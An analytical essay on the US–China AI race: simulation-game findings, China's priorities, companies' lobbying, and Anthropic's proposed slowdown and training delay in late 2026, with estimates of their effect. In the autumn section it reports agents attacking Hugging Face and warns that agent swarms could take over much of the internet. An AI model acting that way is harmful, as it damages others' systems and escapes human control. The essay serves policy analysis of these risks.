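The leader could try to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to show that it won't use it to dominate the other. A promise alone isn't convincing, because a state with worse intentions could make the same one. The leader needs a signal that such a state would find too damaging to send. It can bind itself, for example through a public commitment that would be harmful to break, or it can accept a loss in advance. But a decisive advantage may also let the leader ignore the penalty for breaking its promise.

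### What happened in simulation games

In games, people playing governments and companies have often ended up in a destructive race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which teams play the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours.

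In the games, several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, so there was rarely a single winner. Companies usually sided with their own governments. They stressed safety to officials but often neglected it in their own research. Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was among the most common events across all the games. When the race split the players into national blocs, the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Governments tended to react late, and American elections interrupted long-term plans.

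The games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between competitors, though players struggled to trust agreements and often deceived one another. Over the years, the facilitators became more worried about a direct war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

These games are useful for discovering what could go wrong but are weak evidence of how likely it is. The findings come from a structured interview with three facilitators about sessions they had run, not from a count of what happened in each game. The game puts players in a race from the start and exists partly to teach them about catastrophic risks, so it isn't surprising that they raced and met catastrophes. A player who orders a missile strike also doesn't have to live with the result. The frequent thefts are perhaps the most believable finding, since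 spying on rivals takes few resources and governments already do a lot of it.

### Is China racing for the same thing?

China's government seems more interested in using AI widely than in reaching superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on such a race, and Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates on frontier models while China concentrates on spreading them through its economy. The adoption targets in China's AI+ programme fit this description.

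Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in 2025 that Alibaba was working towards superintelligence. A company can race without its government, although it would need the government's help to get many more chips.

If China's leaders do care most about using AI, they have less reason to accelerate, because a country that is good at using other people's inventions has a high B. Raising B from 40 to 80 lowers the threshold in the two-country game from 18 to 0.3 × 20 = 6, so China would prefer mutual restraint even if the danger were fairly small. It might still change its mind if the United States seemed to be building a weapon. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how it would react to clear evidence of an intelligence explosion in California, and its public statements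 are a poor guide because China has reasons to appear peaceful while it is behind.

### The race as a lobbying argument

American companies have used the race with China to argue for policies that suit them. In 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted material while Chinese companies kept using it. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as wanting "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Anthropic cites the race in arguing for tighter chip controls, and Nvidia in arguing for looser ones.

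A company's objection that a policy would help China can be self-serving and still be correct. The simplest test is how many months the policy would add to the lead or take from it. A ban on training with copyrighted text could shorten the lead considerably. California's safety law barely slows a frontier developer, so a company that objects to it because of China is exaggerating.

Companies may also have selfish reasons to ask for regulation or a slowdown. Established firms can benefit from rules that keep out newcomers, as the economist George Stigler argued in the 1970s. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's appeal in June came only days after it reportedly filed for a stock market listing that valued it at almost $1 trillion. Warning about a product's dangers can advertise its power. But the listing also gave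 Anthropic a strong reason not to slow down alone, so its later actions are better evidence of its motives than the appeal itself.

### The autumn of 2026

In September, the leaders of the main American companies publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast. Amodei started this with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that a more capable swarm of such agents might take over much of the internet in 6 to 12 months.

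Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work in-house with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with China. The New Indian Express lists four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei also wanted to keep China behind through tighter limits on chips and stronger measures against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

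The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company supported the plan within two days, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too. But Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies might only hold back releases, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, governments would find it even harder to see a decisive gain coming.

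Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in his second essay that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

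The six-week delay may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland reports a median estimate that it would push back that date by only 2 to 3 days, which the AI Futures Project thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving algorithms during the six weeks, so the next model starts later but with a better method. The waiting periods would delay dangerous AI more, because they restrict the use of AI to speed up AI research.

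| Wait before a new model can help with capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and the project wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. The model assumes that the wait applies throughout the acceleration and, generously, that the longer wait also applies to every small improvement, starting in January 2027.

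If the estimates are right, Anthropic's six-week delay shortens a seven-month American lead by about 1%. A required wait of 60 to 90 days that applied only to American companies could shorten it by half or more. Chinese companies that rely on distillation might slow down too, but a government that cared about being first would want either a longer lead or a similar rule in China before it accepted such a wait.

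Outsiders also can't confirm that the delay happened. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the post accepts that the delay is real. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on schedule that November, and the delay cost it no immediate sales.

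Neither government has accepted a slowdown. President Trump called fears of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. If they mean this literally, coming second is worth nothing (B = 0). This raises the threshold in the two-country game from 18 to 30, so the United States would race despite much greater dangers. Their actions have been less extreme. Amodei welcomes both a White House accord that recommends steps similar to his evaluators and a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September.

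China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion is understandable, since the plan would have China cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to chips. China has its own plan for a global AI cooperation organisation, and its foreign minister said in the summer that work on it was speeding up, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

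Neither government can learn from the hotline whether the other is accelerating. The hotline could still make restraint more likely if the reported accidents convinced both governments that c is high, because each would then be willing to slow down with less trust in the other.
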